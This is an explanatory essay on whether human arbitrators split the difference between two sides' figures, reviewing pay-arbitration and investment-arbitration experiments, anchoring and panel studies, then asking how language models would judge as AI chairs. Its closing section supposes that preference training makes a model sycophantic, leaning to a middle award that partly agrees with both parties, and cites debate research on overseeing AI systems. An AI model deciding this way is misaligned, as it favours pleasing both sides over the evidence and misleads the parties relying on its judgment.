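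Arbitrators in pay disputes, like other arbitrators, have an incentive to avoid offending either side. In New Jersey's police and fire disputes, for example, each side could strike three names from a list of seven arbitrators. But Farber and Bazerman argue that arbitrators also need a reputation for following the facts. They cite Bloom and Cavanaugh's finding that unions and employers didn't rank arbitrators in opposite orders, which suggests that both sides value some of the same qualities. Bloom gives another reason to compromise, which is that averaging two offers takes less work than weighing the evidence.

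### Six, seven or eight per cent

Suppose a firefighters' union asks for a 10% raise, the city offers 2%, and the facts support 8%. The midpoint between the offers is 6%. Under the formula from the warehouse example, an arbitrator awards 8% if the midpoint weight *w* is 0, 7% if it is one half, and 6% if it is 1.

Farber and Bazerman derive a more general version of this formula from what an arbitrator might want. Their arbitrator dislikes departing from the facts and from either side's offer, and the dislike grows with the square of the distance. If both offers matter equally, the arbitrator in the example chooses the award *A* that makes this total as small as possible:

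(1 − *w*)(*A* − 8)² + *w* × ½[(*A* − 10)² + (*A* − 2)²]

The part about the facts is smallest at 8, and the part about the offers is smallest at their midpoint, 6. The total is smallest at 8 − 2*w*, the weighted average in the formula. Because the distances are squared, a small move away from 8 adds very little to the part about the facts, so even an arbitrator who cares only slightly about the offers will move a little toward their midpoint.

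Estimating *w* from real cases is difficult because, as Farber argued in *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration* (1981), the parties place their offers around the award they expect. If the facts support a raise of 8% and both sides expect that award, the city might offer 6% and the union might ask for 10%. An arbitrator who considered only the facts would then award 8%, the same as one who split the difference. In a hundred such cases, with the facts supporting raises from 3% to 12%, a researcher could find that awards matched the midpoint almost perfectly even though no arbitrator had split the difference.

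The parties' behaviour also gives some reason to doubt that arbitrators simply average the offers. If arbitrators gave any fixed weight to the midpoint, each side would gain by making its offer more extreme, and Bloom notes that every dispute would then end in arbitration. But fewer than a third of bargaining cases end that way, and the final offers are typically no more than a few percentage points apart. Arbitrators might therefore ignore the offers, or trust them less when they are far apart. The parties may have other reasons to make moderate offers, such as wanting to go on working together.

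### The same town with different offers

An experiment can separate the two explanations by changing an offer while keeping the facts the same. Suppose the union in the first example asks for 14% instead of 10%, and the city still offers 2%. The midpoint rises from 6% to 8%. An arbitrator who follows the facts still awards 8%, while one who splits the difference raises the award from 6% to 8%. If the award rises from 7% to 8%, it has moved half as far as the midpoint, so *w* is one half. The researcher can calculate this without knowing what award the facts support, as long as the facts and *w* stay the same.

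*Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration* (Bloom 1986) reports an experiment on conventional arbitration, in which the arbitrator may award any figure. Bloom took four police pay disputes that had gone to arbitration in New Jersey between 1980 and 1983 and prepared three versions of each, identical except for the final offers. The altered files remained coherent because the arguments in the real cases never pointed to one exact figure.

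He mailed the cases to members of the National Academy of Arbitrators, an organisation of experienced North American labour arbitrators. Each received the background to a dispute, both sides' arguments, statistics and a description of New Jersey's arbitration law. Of 527 mailings, 55 produced a usable decision. The table gives the results for two of the four towns, with figures from his 1987 revision.

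| Town | Employer's offer | Union's offer | Midpoint | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Bergen | 0% | 14% | 7% | 6.97% |
| North Bergen | 3.5% | 9% | 6.25% | 5.70% |
| North Bergen | 0% | 9% | 4.5% | 4.30% |
| Mount Olive | 7.4% | 9.8% | 8.6% | 7.68% |
| Mount Olive | 6.8% | 9.2% | 8% | 7.60% |
| Mount Olive | 6% | 8.4% | 7.2% | 7.18% |

In North Bergen, the employer offered no raise. When the union asked for 9% instead of 14% and nothing else in the file changed, the midpoint between the offers fell by 2.5 percentage points and the average award fell by almost 2.7.

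Across all four towns, the award rose by 0.88 of a point for each one-point rise in the midpoint. The midpoint alone explained 44.7% of the variation in awards. Adding the town, which represented all the facts of the case, raised this only to 45%. Bloom concluded that arbitrators tended to split the difference with "virtually no evidence of systematic reference to the facts of the cases".

But Bloom didn't conclude that each arbitrator had simply averaged the offers. Only 8 of the 55 awards equalled the midpoint, and awards typically differed by about 1.4 percentage points from the figure predicted from the midpoint and the town. Almost all the arbitrators also wrote a paragraph justifying their award by the facts. Bloom suggests that they weighed the facts, but so differently from one another that the effects looked like random noise. One arbitrator might care most about pay in neighbouring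 towns and award 9%, while another worries about the town's budget and awards 4%. This could explain why the facts seemed to have so little effect, but it doesn't explain why awards rose when the offers did.

Realistic offers already reflect the facts, so an arbitrator who follows the offers also follows the facts indirectly. In the 1987 version, Bloom is therefore more careful and says only that arbitrators made little *additional* systematic use of the facts.

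The estimate of 0.88 is also imprecise, with a margin of error that includes midpoint weights as low as 0.3. The estimates for individual towns range from 0.37 in Mount Olive to 1.38 in Mahwah, with Camden at 0.79 and North Bergen at 0.98. North Bergen's 14 decisions count for about three fifths of the overall estimate, because Bloom varied the offers most there. Only Mount Olive's estimate is precise enough to rule out both ignoring the offers and splitting the difference completely. If its arbitrators were typical, arbitrators give the midpoint a little over a third of the weight.

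Bloom also estimated that if arbitrators didn't see the offers, about a third of their awards would cut pay by more than 8.5% or raise it by more than 15%, which is hard to believe of experienced arbitrators. He got this spread by dividing the 1.4 points of scatter by 0.12, the weight his estimate left for the facts. If that weight were one half, the same calculation would give a spread about a quarter as large.

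Bloom reports that 78% of the arbitrators said the exercise captured the main features of interest arbitration at least reasonably well. But they weren't paid, and no union or employer would see the result and decide whether to hire them again. Some may have saved time by choosing a figure near the middle, so the experiment could overstate how much arbitrators compromise in real cases. It could also understate it, because arbitrators who compromise to win future work had no reason to do so here.

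### Twenty-five employers and one set of offers each

Bazerman and Farber had already run a larger experiment with different results. They described 25 imaginary private employers and asked arbitrators to set one year's wages at each. Sixty-four arbitrators made 1,522 usable decisions. The facts were mostly numbers, such as inflation, wages for similar work nearby and recent raises elsewhere in the industry. The researchers varied the offers independently of these facts, so neither side could have placed its offer around the expected award.

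One case concerned a radio and broadcasting company that paid $8.44 an hour. Similar workers in the town earned $8.31, the national average for the industry was $8.23, inflation was 11%, and comparable agreements gave raises of about 8%. The company's finances were fair. Management offered a raise of 1.4%, and the union asked for 13.2%. Farber and Bazerman use the arbitrators' decisions across all 25 cases to estimate what raise the facts alone would support, which for this company is about 8.5%. The midpoint between the offers is 7.3%. Their model predicts an award of about 8.3%, so the offers lower the award only slightly from the raise the facts alone would support.

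Their estimate of the weight on the facts depends on how far apart the offers are:

weight on the facts = 0.75 + 1.69 × gap between the offers

The gap between the offers is expressed as a proportion, so 10 percentage points is roughly 0.10. When the offers almost coincide, the facts get about three quarters of the weight. That share rises to about 86% at the average gap in the experiment, nearly 7 points, and to 96% at the widest, about 12 points. Extreme offers therefore had less influence. *Arbitrator Decision Making* (Bazerman and Farber, 1985) also reports this. Management's offer counted about twice as much as the union's, so the weight on the offers isn't exactly a weight on their midpoint.

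If real arbitrators behaved this way, exaggerating would gain a party much less. Suppose again that the facts support 8%, the city offers 2%, and the union raises its demand from 10% to 14%. An arbitrator who splits the difference would raise the award by 2 points. With the weights from this experiment, and counting the two offers equally for simplicity, the award would rise by about a quarter of a point. Bloom looked in his own data and found no sign that arbitrators relied more on the facts when the offers were far apart, but with only 55 decisions he could easily have missed the effect.

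The main weakness of the larger experiment is that some of the offers were unrealistic. The researchers varied offers and facts independently, so management might offer 8% and the union ask for 12% when the facts supported only 5%, which no real employer would do. About a quarter of all awards exactly equalled one side's offer, and another 13% were below management's or above the union's.

An arbitrator who awards 8% in this situation has let the offers change the result but hasn't averaged them, since the midpoint is 10%. The arbitrator has only refused to give workers less than their employer is willing to pay, yet the formula would still assign the midpoint a weight of 0.6. A commercial tribunal does much the same when it awards at least what the respondent admits owing.

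Farber and Bazerman used these awards to help estimate what the facts supported, but they estimated the weight arbitrators gave to the offers only from awards strictly between the two sides' figures. Bloom rightly objects that this leaves out strong evidence that arbitrators pay attention to offers. But many of the omitted awards are evidence that arbitrators respect the parties' limits, which is different from splitting the difference. The omission therefore matters more for whether offers influence arbitrators at all than for whether arbitrators prefer the middle.

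The two experiments' results may also differ because they gave arbitrators different kinds of facts. An arbitrator who reads that comparable raises are 8% has a figure to start from. Bloom's arbitrators read competing arguments that could each support a range of figures, so they had more reason to use the offers as a guide. The larger experiment also included absurd offers, which may have taught arbitrators to distrust the sensible ones. If vague facts make arbitrators rely on offers, the midpoint should matter more in a claim for ten years of lost profits than in a claim for repair costs backed by invoices.

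### What New Jersey's real awards add

Unlike the experiments, Ashenfelter and Bloom's *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* examines real pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police unions. State law let an arbitrator choose any figure only if both sides agreed to conventional arbitration. Otherwise the dispute went to final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator had to adopt one side's offer unchanged.

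Conventional awards seldom mention the final offers, but final-offer cases record both offers and the arbitrator's choice. If an arbitrator chooses a union's 9% over a town's 5%, the arbitrator probably thinks the right figure is above 7%. From many such choices, Ashenfelter and Bloom could estimate how much weight arbitrators give to different facts, then check whether the same weights explained the conventional awards without any reference to offers. They found that arbitrators seemed to apply the same standards under both systems, which counts against the idea that conventional arbitrators mostly average the two offers.

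Bloom later thought that his own method was not a particularly strong test of mechanical compromise, and that the answer changed when the model included more facts. Part of the problem is that, without data on the offers, an arbitrator who averaged them would seem to follow the facts, because the parties had already taken the facts into account when they made their offers. The model also left out influences that arbitrators mention, such as how well each side argued its case.

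### Making the arbitrator choose one side

Final-offer arbitration became popular because critics believed ordinary arbitration discouraged bargaining. A union that expects the arbitrator to split the difference has little reason to lower its demand from 10% to 9% beforehand. Under final-offer arbitration, an unreasonable offer makes the other side more likely to win.

Farber and Bazerman argue that arbitrators in this system work out their own figure from the facts and choose the offer closer to it. If an arbitrator's figure is an 8% raise, the city offers 2% and the union asks for 10%, the union wins. If the city had offered 7%, it would have won.

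The parties rarely know exactly what the arbitrator will think. Suppose both believe that the arbitrator's figure is equally likely to fall anywhere from 6% to 10%, and the city offers 6%. A union that asks for 10% wins if the arbitrator's figure is above 8%, which is half the time, and so gets 8% on average. It would win 62.5% of the time if it asked for 9% and 37.5% of the time if it asked for 11%, but would average about 7.9% in either case. A union that cares only about the average therefore asks for 10%. By the same reasoning, the city does best to offer 6%. The system discourages extreme offers, but it doesn't bring the two sides together while they remain uncertain about the arbitrator.

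A union that fears ending up with 6% may still prefer to ask for 9%. It gives up an eighth of a point on average for a better chance of winning. Bloom explains that final-offer arbitration is meant to draw concessions from cautious negotiators in this way.

Cautious offers could also explain why New Jersey's police unions won a high proportion of their final-offer cases. Ashenfelter and Bloom concluded that the arbitrators were impartial. They found that raises were lower on average, and varied less, under final-offer arbitration than under conventional arbitration. But the parties had a say in which system they used, so the difference in raises may partly reflect different kinds of disputes.

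In Farber and Bazerman's experiment, the arbitrators also had to choose between the same offers, and they chose management's 64% of the time. The midpoint of the offers happened to average nearly 11%, while the arbitrators thought the facts supported about 9.5%, so management's offer was usually closer to what they thought was right. Their choices agreed well with the awards they had made when free to set any figure, but they made the two decisions one after the other and may have wanted to look consistent.

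Major League Baseball is the best-known user of final-offer arbitration. If players lose most of their hearings, the arbitrators may favour the clubs, or the players may have asked for too much. Counting wins can't show which is true, or reveal a habit of splitting the difference, since the rules forbid it. University of Arkansas' *Arbitration Disputants Should Share Bids before Decisions on How Much to Invest* reports that economists there found it socially optimal for both offers to be visible before the parties decide how much to spend on building a case.

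Choosing a good offer also takes skill. *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents* covers the 18 years in which New Jersey used final-offer arbitration for police and firefighters. Parties who prepared and presented their own offers did worse than those who hired experts. Experts might help by persuading the arbitrator, or by stopping a union that overrates its case from asking for too much. Either way, a town that can't afford good advice could lose even with a strong case.

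### When both offers are poor

Final-offer arbitration isn't necessarily more accurate than splitting the difference. In the example with offers of 6% and 10%, suppose the arbitrator's own figure is the one the facts support. The closer offer misses that figure by 1 point on average, and so does the midpoint of 8%. Splitting the difference is less accurate than final-offer arbitration when the right figure is near 6% or 10%, but more accurate when it is near 8%.

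The results can be much worse if both sides misjudge the case. Suppose the facts support 8%, but the city offers 2% and the union asks for 13%. The union's offer is closer, so the arbitrator has to award 13%. An arbitrator who split the difference would have awarded 7.5%, and one free to follow the facts would have awarded 8%. The risk of such an award may frighten the parties into settling, which is the main purpose of the system, but it doesn't help a city that fails to settle and then loses.

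Iowa reduced this risk for its public employees by giving the arbitrator a third option, the recommendation of a neutral person who had already looked at the dispute. If that person had recommended 7%, the arbitrator could have chosen that instead of 2% or 13%.

Farber thought that the parties' expectations explained much of the apparent splitting, but accepted that an arbitrator who responds to demands can still discourage concessions. He proposed a different solution, a closed-offer procedure that would make the award independent of the parties' positions in negotiation. A union that came down from 10% to 9% while bargaining would then lose nothing if the talks failed. The arbitrator would lose some useful information about what each side could accept, and Bloom suggests that awards might vary more as a result, unless arbitrators studied the facts more closely.

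A commercial tribunal that appoints its own expert could do something similar. The expert would value the warehouse owner's loss before learning that the owner wants 10 million and the builder concedes 2 million.

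## What do arbitrators do when given the same case?

When 98 international arbitrators valued the same expropriated land, their awards averaged almost exactly the midpoint between the two sides' figures, but only two of them chose that midpoint. Like the arbitrators in the pay experiments, they decided alone, but they had a legal standard to apply. Fewer studies compare panels with sole arbitrators, but the largest found that panels compromise less.

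### A beach worth 1 million, 10 million or 50 million

Franck, van Aaken and colleagues ran experiments at the 2014 congress of the International Council for Commercial Arbitration (ICCA) in Miami, reported in *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind* (2017). They handed out short written disputes during the first plenary session and analysed the answers of 262 people who had sat as arbitrators, half of whom had decided ten cases or more. Some disputes had several versions, which the instructions didn't mention.

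In one dispute, a state passed a law that stopped a developer from using beachfront land the developer owned. Both sides accepted that the state owed compensation, so the arbitrators only had to decide the amount. The legal standard was fair market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The case had two versions. The state's expert valued the land at $1 million in both, while the developer's expert valued it at $10 million in one and $50 million in the other. The researchers called both experts' reports credible and listed the kinds of data behind them, such as past sales and demand for beach rentals. A quarter of the arbitrators complained that they had too little information.

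| Millions of dollars | Investor's expert says 10 | Investor's expert says 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of arbitrators | 45 | 53 |
| Exact midpoint | 5.5 | 25.5 |
| Average award | 5.8 | 24.8 |
| A quarter awarded this or less | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| A quarter awarded this or more | 10 | 44.5 |

The arbitrators disagreed more widely than the averages suggest. Across both versions, 26 arbitrators (26.5%) awarded the investor's figure and 13 (13%) awarded the state's. Five awarded less than the state admitted owing, perhaps because they had misread the question. Only two (2%) awarded the exact midpoint. Franck and colleagues concluded that arbitrators, as a group, don't split the difference.

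The paper gives the median award in the first version as $50 million. This must be a misprint, because no arbitrator awarded more than the $10 million the investor's expert had proposed. A median of $5 million would fit the other figures.

### Half the claim or half the gap

The exact midpoint isn't a round number in either version. An arbitrator who wanted an easy middle figure might halve the claim and award $5 million in one version or $25 million in the other. Franck and colleagues wouldn't have counted either award as a compromise, because they measured how far each award lay between the two experts' figures. For example, $5 million is only 44% of the way from $1 million to $10 million.

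Ten arbitrators were at 44%, and five were at 49%. The paper doesn't convert these percentages back into dollars or show which version each arbitrator answered, but we can do the conversion and look for round numbers.

| Position between the experts | Arbitrators | Likely award | Possible reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $5.5 million or $25.5 million | Exact midpoint |
| 49% | 5 | $25 million | Half of the 50 million claimed |
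| 48% | 2 | $24.5 million | Half the gap, without adding back the 1 million conceded |
| 44% | 10 | $5 million | Half of the 10 million claimed |
| 39% | 5 | $4.5 million or $20 million | Half the gap, or just a round number |

If the first four rows are right, 19 of the 98 arbitrators (19%) roughly halved the difference, and the last row could raise that to 24%. Even the lower figure is about ten times the paper's 2%. Still, at least three quarters of the arbitrators did something else, so the conclusion that most of them don't split the difference still holds.

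Halving wasn't necessarily a compromise either. An arbitrator with two credible valuations and no way to tell which is better might reasonably average them, because the average would often be closer to the true value than a guess about which expert was right. Another arbitrator, also trying to decide on the evidence, might think the investor had to prove its loss and had failed to prove more than the state conceded.

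### What an extra 40 million buys

Raising the investor's valuation from $10 million to $50 million raised the midpoint by $20 million and the average award by $19 million. The weighting formula from the pay experiments gives the group a midpoint weight of about 0.95, slightly above the 0.88 that Bloom estimated for police pay.

Some arbitrators followed one expert, some chose the middle and some settled on another figure. The weight would be exactly 1 even if half of them always adopted the state's figure and half always adopted the investor's, so it doesn't show that each arbitrator chose the middle. The same is true of the real awards that averaged half the claim.

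The comparison with Bloom is also imperfect, because he changed only the offers, while here the investor's evidence changed too. If a credible expert says the land is worth $50 million, an arbitrator has a better reason to award a large sum than if the expert says $10 million. A cleaner test would keep both valuations fixed and change only the amount the investor demanded.

The result should still worry a state facing an inflated valuation. On average, awards were 53% of the way from the state's figure to the investor's in the first version and 49% in the second. Franck and colleagues found no reliable difference between the versions and took this as a sign that arbitrators were equally inclined to compromise in both. The arbitrators also showed no clear sign of becoming more sceptical when the investor's figure was fifty times the state's rather than ten. In Farber and Bazerman's pay experiment,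 by contrast, offers had less influence when they were far apart. An investor who found a credible expert willing to say $50 million would have gained a great deal, even though few arbitrators chose the exact midpoint.

### A figure mentioned at dinner

A number can influence an award even if it isn't evidence. People's estimates tend to shift toward a number they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the classic demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. According to Global Arbitration News' *Anchoring Arbitral Tribunals with Nondescript Information* (2016), the average answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at a higher number.

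Numbers mentioned in a case can sway judges too. Franck and colleagues describe an experiment in which American judges set damages for a road accident. Some of them also read the defendant's argument that the claim didn't reach the $75,000 minimum for the court to hear it, and they awarded about 30% less than the others. In another experiment, a woman claiming damages for discrimination mentioned a similar case she had seen on a television court show. Judges who were told that the award on the show was $415,300 gave her twice as much on average as judges who heard about the show without the figure.

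The arbitrators in Miami faced a similar test. Each was asked to imagine chairing a tribunal in a case where a state had raided a foreign law firm. The tribunal had to decide how much the state owed for harm that has no market price, such as lost reputation. In the scenario, one of the other two arbitrators mentions over dinner an unrelated American court judgment against Sudan over the bombing of a ship. The researchers varied only the damages in that judgment.

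| Damages mentioned at dinner | Arbitrators | Median award | A quarter awarded this or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No figure | 49 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| $1 million | 55 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| $50 million | 59 | $1 million | $5 million |
| $300 million | 55 | $1 million | $10 million |

A large irrelevant number raised the median award tenfold. The effect is less certain than the table suggests, because a few enormous awards distorted the averages. Arbitrators who heard no figure awarded more on average ($10.3 million) than those who heard $50 million ($5.5 million). The differences were statistically significant after the researchers limited the influence of extreme awards, but a test that compared only the order of the awards narrowly missed the usual threshold.

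This suggests that a party appointee could influence the chair without any bargaining. Suppose the evidence in the warehouse case supports 9 million, and the builder's appointee remarks over dinner that a similar warehouse cost 3 million to repair. The chair might then award 8 million and sincerely believe that the figure came from the evidence. To an outsider, the result would look the same as a bargain, even though no arbitrator traded a vote and the chair never considered the midpoint. Letting the chair decide alone when there is no majority wouldn't prevent this influence.

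Arbitrators may also be poor judges of their own susceptibility. In the same survey, nearly 85% of those asked rated themselves above the median arbitrator in the room at making accurate and impartial decisions, and nearly 92% did so for efficiency. This fits the flattering answers arbitrators gave in the Queen Mary survey.

Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2018) raised the question of whether parties could exploit anchoring to influence damages. Franck and colleagues suggest making claimants support their figures with evidence from the start and penalising unreasonable claims through costs orders. These measures would discourage invented numbers, but would do less to counter a professional report that values a beach at $50 million.

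### Telling arbitrators who appointed them

Another of the Miami disputes tested whether arbitrators favour the side that chose them. A company had bought the right to mine a site, and both parties had been wrong about whether it contained gold or fool's gold. Under the instructions, such a shared mistake allowed a party to escape the contract. Some arbitrators read that the claimant had appointed them, others that the respondent had, and the rest that an institution had.

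About nine in ten arbitrators cancelled the contract, whoever had appointed them: 90.7% of the claimant's appointees, 88.8% of the respondent's and 90.1% of the institution's. This is evidence against the idea that appointees automatically vote for their own side, at least on a yes-or-no question with a clear legal rule. But these arbitrators only imagined being appointed for a few minutes, which is very different from working on a case for two or three years and hoping for another appointment.

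Appointees may show more loyalty when the law gives them more freedom. Franck and colleagues cite a preliminary experiment by Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev in which the winning side's appointee often made the loser pay all the costs. They caution that winning investors usually recover their costs anyway, while winning states don't, which could explain some of the result.

### Sixteen panels and fifteen individuals

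None of the Miami arbitrators deliberated with colleagues, but Aaron (2015) compared panels with individuals in a small exercise. Sixty-three people watched the same arbitration hearing, in which one company, Bagger, claimed damages from another, Delishco. Forty-eight of them then decided the case in 16 panels of three, and the other 15 decided it alone.

Panels and sole arbitrators found no liability at almost the same rate, 5 of 16 panels and 4 of 15 sole arbitrators. Aaron had expected panels to find Delishco liable more often than sole arbitrators, because a member who wanted to dismiss the claim and one who wanted to grant it might agree on liability in exchange for a lower award. If one of those five panels had found Delishco liable, panels would have had the lower rate of no-liability findings. A study would need about ninety decisions from panels and ninety from sole arbitrators to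 have a good chance of detecting even a difference of 20 percentage points.

Aaron also expected sole arbitrators to make more extreme awards. The table covers the 22 decisions that found liability.

| Award | Panels | Sole arbitrators |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except fees or costs | 1 | 1 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | 5 | 1 |
| $3.5 million to $4.5 million | 4 | 7 |
| $7 million | 1 | 1 |
| $130 million | 0 | 1 |

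The arbitrator who awarded $130 million seems to have reached that figure partly by confusing 50 million bags with $50 million in profits. Aaron calculated that the same reasoning with the right numbers would give $13 million, still the highest award. Without that arbitrator, awards by panels and by individuals covered the same range, from nothing to $7 million.

The median award was $1.5 million for panels and $3.5 million for sole arbitrators. We would expect panels to award less if members who doubted liability had agreed to it in return for a smaller sum. However, there were only 11 awards of each kind, and seven of the sole arbitrators awarded $3.5 million, so a few different decisions could have removed the gap.

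Aaron had also told 14 of the 31 panels and individual arbitrators that the parties had privately agreed on a minimum and a maximum payment. This might have made those 14 bolder, since neither side could suffer an extreme result. Because only some were told, the small groups are even harder to compare. She concluded that the awards proved nothing either way about panels.

The exercise couldn't have tested Reisman's claim about party appointees anyway, because the panels had "All Neutral Members", according to Mitchell Hamline School of Law's *Decision and Award Form for Three-Member Neutral Arbitration Panel* (2024).

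### When three arbitrators became one

Much better evidence comes from a rule change at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms and runs arbitrations between them and their customers. Until March 2009, three arbitrators heard claims above $50,000. FINRA then raised the threshold to $100,000 to cope with a heavy caseload, not to change the awards, so one arbitrator heard claims between the two amounts.

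In *Individual vs. Group Decision-Making*, Gershoni (2019) compared awards on these claims before and after the change. Awards might have changed for other reasons, such as the financial crisis, so she also looked at smaller and larger claims, for which the number of arbitrators stayed the same. Suppose the share of all-or-nothing awards fell by 15 percentage points among the affected claims but rose by 5 points among the others. The switch to sole arbitrators would then account for a fall of 20 points.

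Her actual estimate was also about 20 points. Panels were that much more likely than sole arbitrators to grant a customer's whole claim or dismiss it completely. The same arbitrators made more extreme decisions on panels than alone, so the difference wasn't due to bolder arbitrators sitting on panels.

Panels granted about twice as many claims in full as sole arbitrators did, and majority voting can't easily explain this. Gershoni's results imply that sole arbitrators granted roughly one claim in ten in full and dismissed roughly six in ten. If three such arbitrators formed their views independently and adopted the middle figure, they would dismiss about 65% of claims but grant only about 3% in full, because two of them would have to favour a full award. The panel members must have influenced one another, or felt freer to follow their own views.

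Gershoni prefers the second explanation. A sole arbitrator who awards a customer everything may look biased to brokerage firms, which can strike the arbitrator from the next list. On a panel, outsiders can't be sure which arbitrator wanted which outcome. She found no such difference in disputes within the industry, where the two sides don't belong to opposing camps that could suspect an arbitrator of favouritism. This supports Posner's argument that arbitrators compromise to protect their reputations, but suggests that the pressure to do so is greater on a sole arbitrator than on a chair.

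Many practitioners expect panels to make more moderate awards than single arbitrators. The American Bar Association's *Single Arbitrator or Three Arbitrator Panel* argues that three arbitrators seldom reach exactly the same result, so they normally have to compromise to avoid a dissent. FINRA panels need only a majority but almost never record a dissent, which suggests that their members want to agree. Yet they make fewer moderate awards than single arbitrators, so wanting to agree evidently doesn't always lead arbitrators to a moderate award.

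The claims in Gershoni's study were small by the standards of commercial arbitration, and most FINRA claims end before a hearing. She counted settlements at or after the hearing stage as moderate awards, so her result partly reflects settlements. She also couldn't tell whether the panels' bolder decisions were more accurate. Most importantly, both sides chose all three arbitrators by striking and ranking names on lists, so Reisman could still be right about chairs who sit between two partisans. But the need to agree with two colleagues does not by itself make arbitrators split the difference.

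### Groups can correct a mistake or enlarge it

Research on other groups is mixed. Gershoni cites laboratory studies going back to 1961 in which discussion made groups more extreme in the direction their members already leaned. But in the only earlier comparison outside the laboratory that she knew of, Adams and Ferreira (2010) found that small groups made more moderate decisions than individuals. Studies of mock juries are largely inconclusive.

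It is also unclear whether a panel would resist an anchor better than one person. One arbitrator might point out that the judgment against Sudan is irrelevant, or all three might have heard the figure and mistake their shared impression for independent agreement. Franck and colleagues thought deliberation could either reduce anchoring or make it worse, and called for research on panels.

Soia Mentschikoff also ran an experiment on how arbitrators reach agreement. Half a century later, Klykova (2014) re-examined the raw results in *Bias in Arbitral Decision-Making* and found that subjective factors had affected both the arbitrators' own judgments and how they reached a consensus.

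British researchers have shown that a larger experiment with working tribunals is practical. In *Tribunal Decision-Making*, Genn and Thomas had panels around the country decide the same real disability benefit appeal during a normal working day. Some panels read only the papers, while others also watched a film of the hearing. JAMS's *How Advocates and Arbitrators May Use Psychology to Improve Panel Selection* reports that 66 three-member tribunals took part and applies the findings to arbitration.

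Arbitration researchers could adapt this design by giving the warehouse case to several dozen panels and having every member write down a figure before discussion. In half the panels, two members would learn that opposite sides had appointed them. If the chairs in those panels moved further from their first figures toward the midpoint than the other chairs did, the appointments would be the likely cause. The researchers could also mention an irrelevant number to only one member of some panels and see whether it affected the award.

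## How do language models decide between two opposing advocates?

When a language model judges between two opposing advocates, it usually picks a winner, even on questions where it would decline to take sides if asked directly. Its choice can depend on which advocate argued better and which one spoke first. Researchers don't know whether it would split the difference over an amount of money, because in nearly all their experiments they ask it for a verdict instead of a figure.

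A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to write replies to the text it receives. An AI chair would be an LLM that reads the submissions of two advocate agents (AI systems instructed to argue opposing sides) and decides between them.

### Which human causes of compromise carry over?

An AI chair that decides alone doesn't need anyone else's vote, so it never has to raise an award from 7 million to 8 million to get a majority. It also earns no fees and doesn't seek further appointments, so Posner's argument that arbitrators avoid angering either side doesn't apply to it directly.

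The parties might still choose the model together. If each side rejects models that have recently ruled against parties like it, the remaining models could be those with a record of middling awards, as with human chairs. The company that sells the model also wants both owners and builders as customers.

An AI chair might compromise for other reasons, unrelated to votes or fees. It reads the same two figures as a human chair, and either could anchor its decision. Like the arbitrators in Miami, it may also average two credible valuations because it can't tell which is better.

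A language model may also split the difference because of how it was trained, a cause that human arbitrators don't share. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's replies, then train it to produce the kind that people prefer. This can make the model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with whoever is talking to it. An AI chair hears from two parties, and it can partly agree with both by making an award in the middle. Developers also often train models to be even-handed about politics, and a model might be just as even-handed in a building dispute where the evidence favours one side.

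But training on human approval could also push a model away from the middle. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reviews research in which such training made models express high certainty even when they were wrong. An overconfident model acting as judge would be more likely to give one side everything than to award half.

Prasad and Nguyen's own experiment measured the confidence of advocates, not judges. Ten models held 60 debates on policy questions and privately estimated their chances of winning. Their average estimate rose from 73% before they saw the other side's case to 83% by the end. In 62% of the debates, both sides' final estimates of their own chances were 75% or more. An AI chair would therefore learn little by asking advocate agents how strong their cases are. Parties who relied on such agents for advice might also settle less often, since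 both would expect to win.

### Three ways to get the warehouse wrong

An AI chair could make at least three different mistakes, and researchers can easily confuse them. Suppose again that the owner claims 10 million, the builder concedes 2 million and the evidence supports 9 million. The chair hears the same case four times. The owner has the more skilful advocate agent in two hearings and the builder does in the other two, and the agents take turns speaking first. The table shows what four imaginary chairs would award, in millions.

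| How the chair decides | Owner's agent better and first | Owner's agent better but last | Builder's agent better but last | Builder's agent better and first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Moves to the midpoint | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Follows the better advocate | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Follows the first speaker | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 6 |

The three faulty chairs all award 6 million on average, but only one ever awards that amount. A researcher who published only the averages would conclude that all three split the difference.

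Most experiments make the judge choose one of two answers, which hides nearly every compromise. Suppose the advocates argue for 10 million and 2 million, and the evidence supports 9 million. An AI chair that gives half the weight to the midpoint, 6 million, would award 7.5 million. If it had to choose one of the advocates' figures, it would choose 10 million, because that is closer to 7.5 million. A chair that follows only the evidence would make the same choice. This happens at any midpoint weight below 1, because the award stays on the same side of the midpoint as the figure the evidence supports.

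At a weight of exactly 1, both figures are equally far from the chair's own, so the choice must depend on something else, possibly the order in which they appear. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that models with no clear preference between two outcomes sometimes picked the option labelled A every time, or the one labelled B every time, whatever the outcomes were. A forced choice could therefore make a chair that would otherwise split the difference appear to favour the first speaker.

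### Questions with a right answer

Much of the evidence comes from research on whether a less knowledgeable judge can supervise more capable AI systems by listening to them argue. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early experiment. Two models read a science-fiction story, then one argued for the correct answer to a question about it and the other for a wrong answer. The judge couldn't see the story, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine.

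After three rounds of debate, model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% with no help and 54% with a single adviser who was equally likely to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human judges reached 88% after a debate. A model that could read the story reached about 92%. An AI chair would normally have the documents as well as the submissions, so the 76% may understate how well the same model would do in that role.

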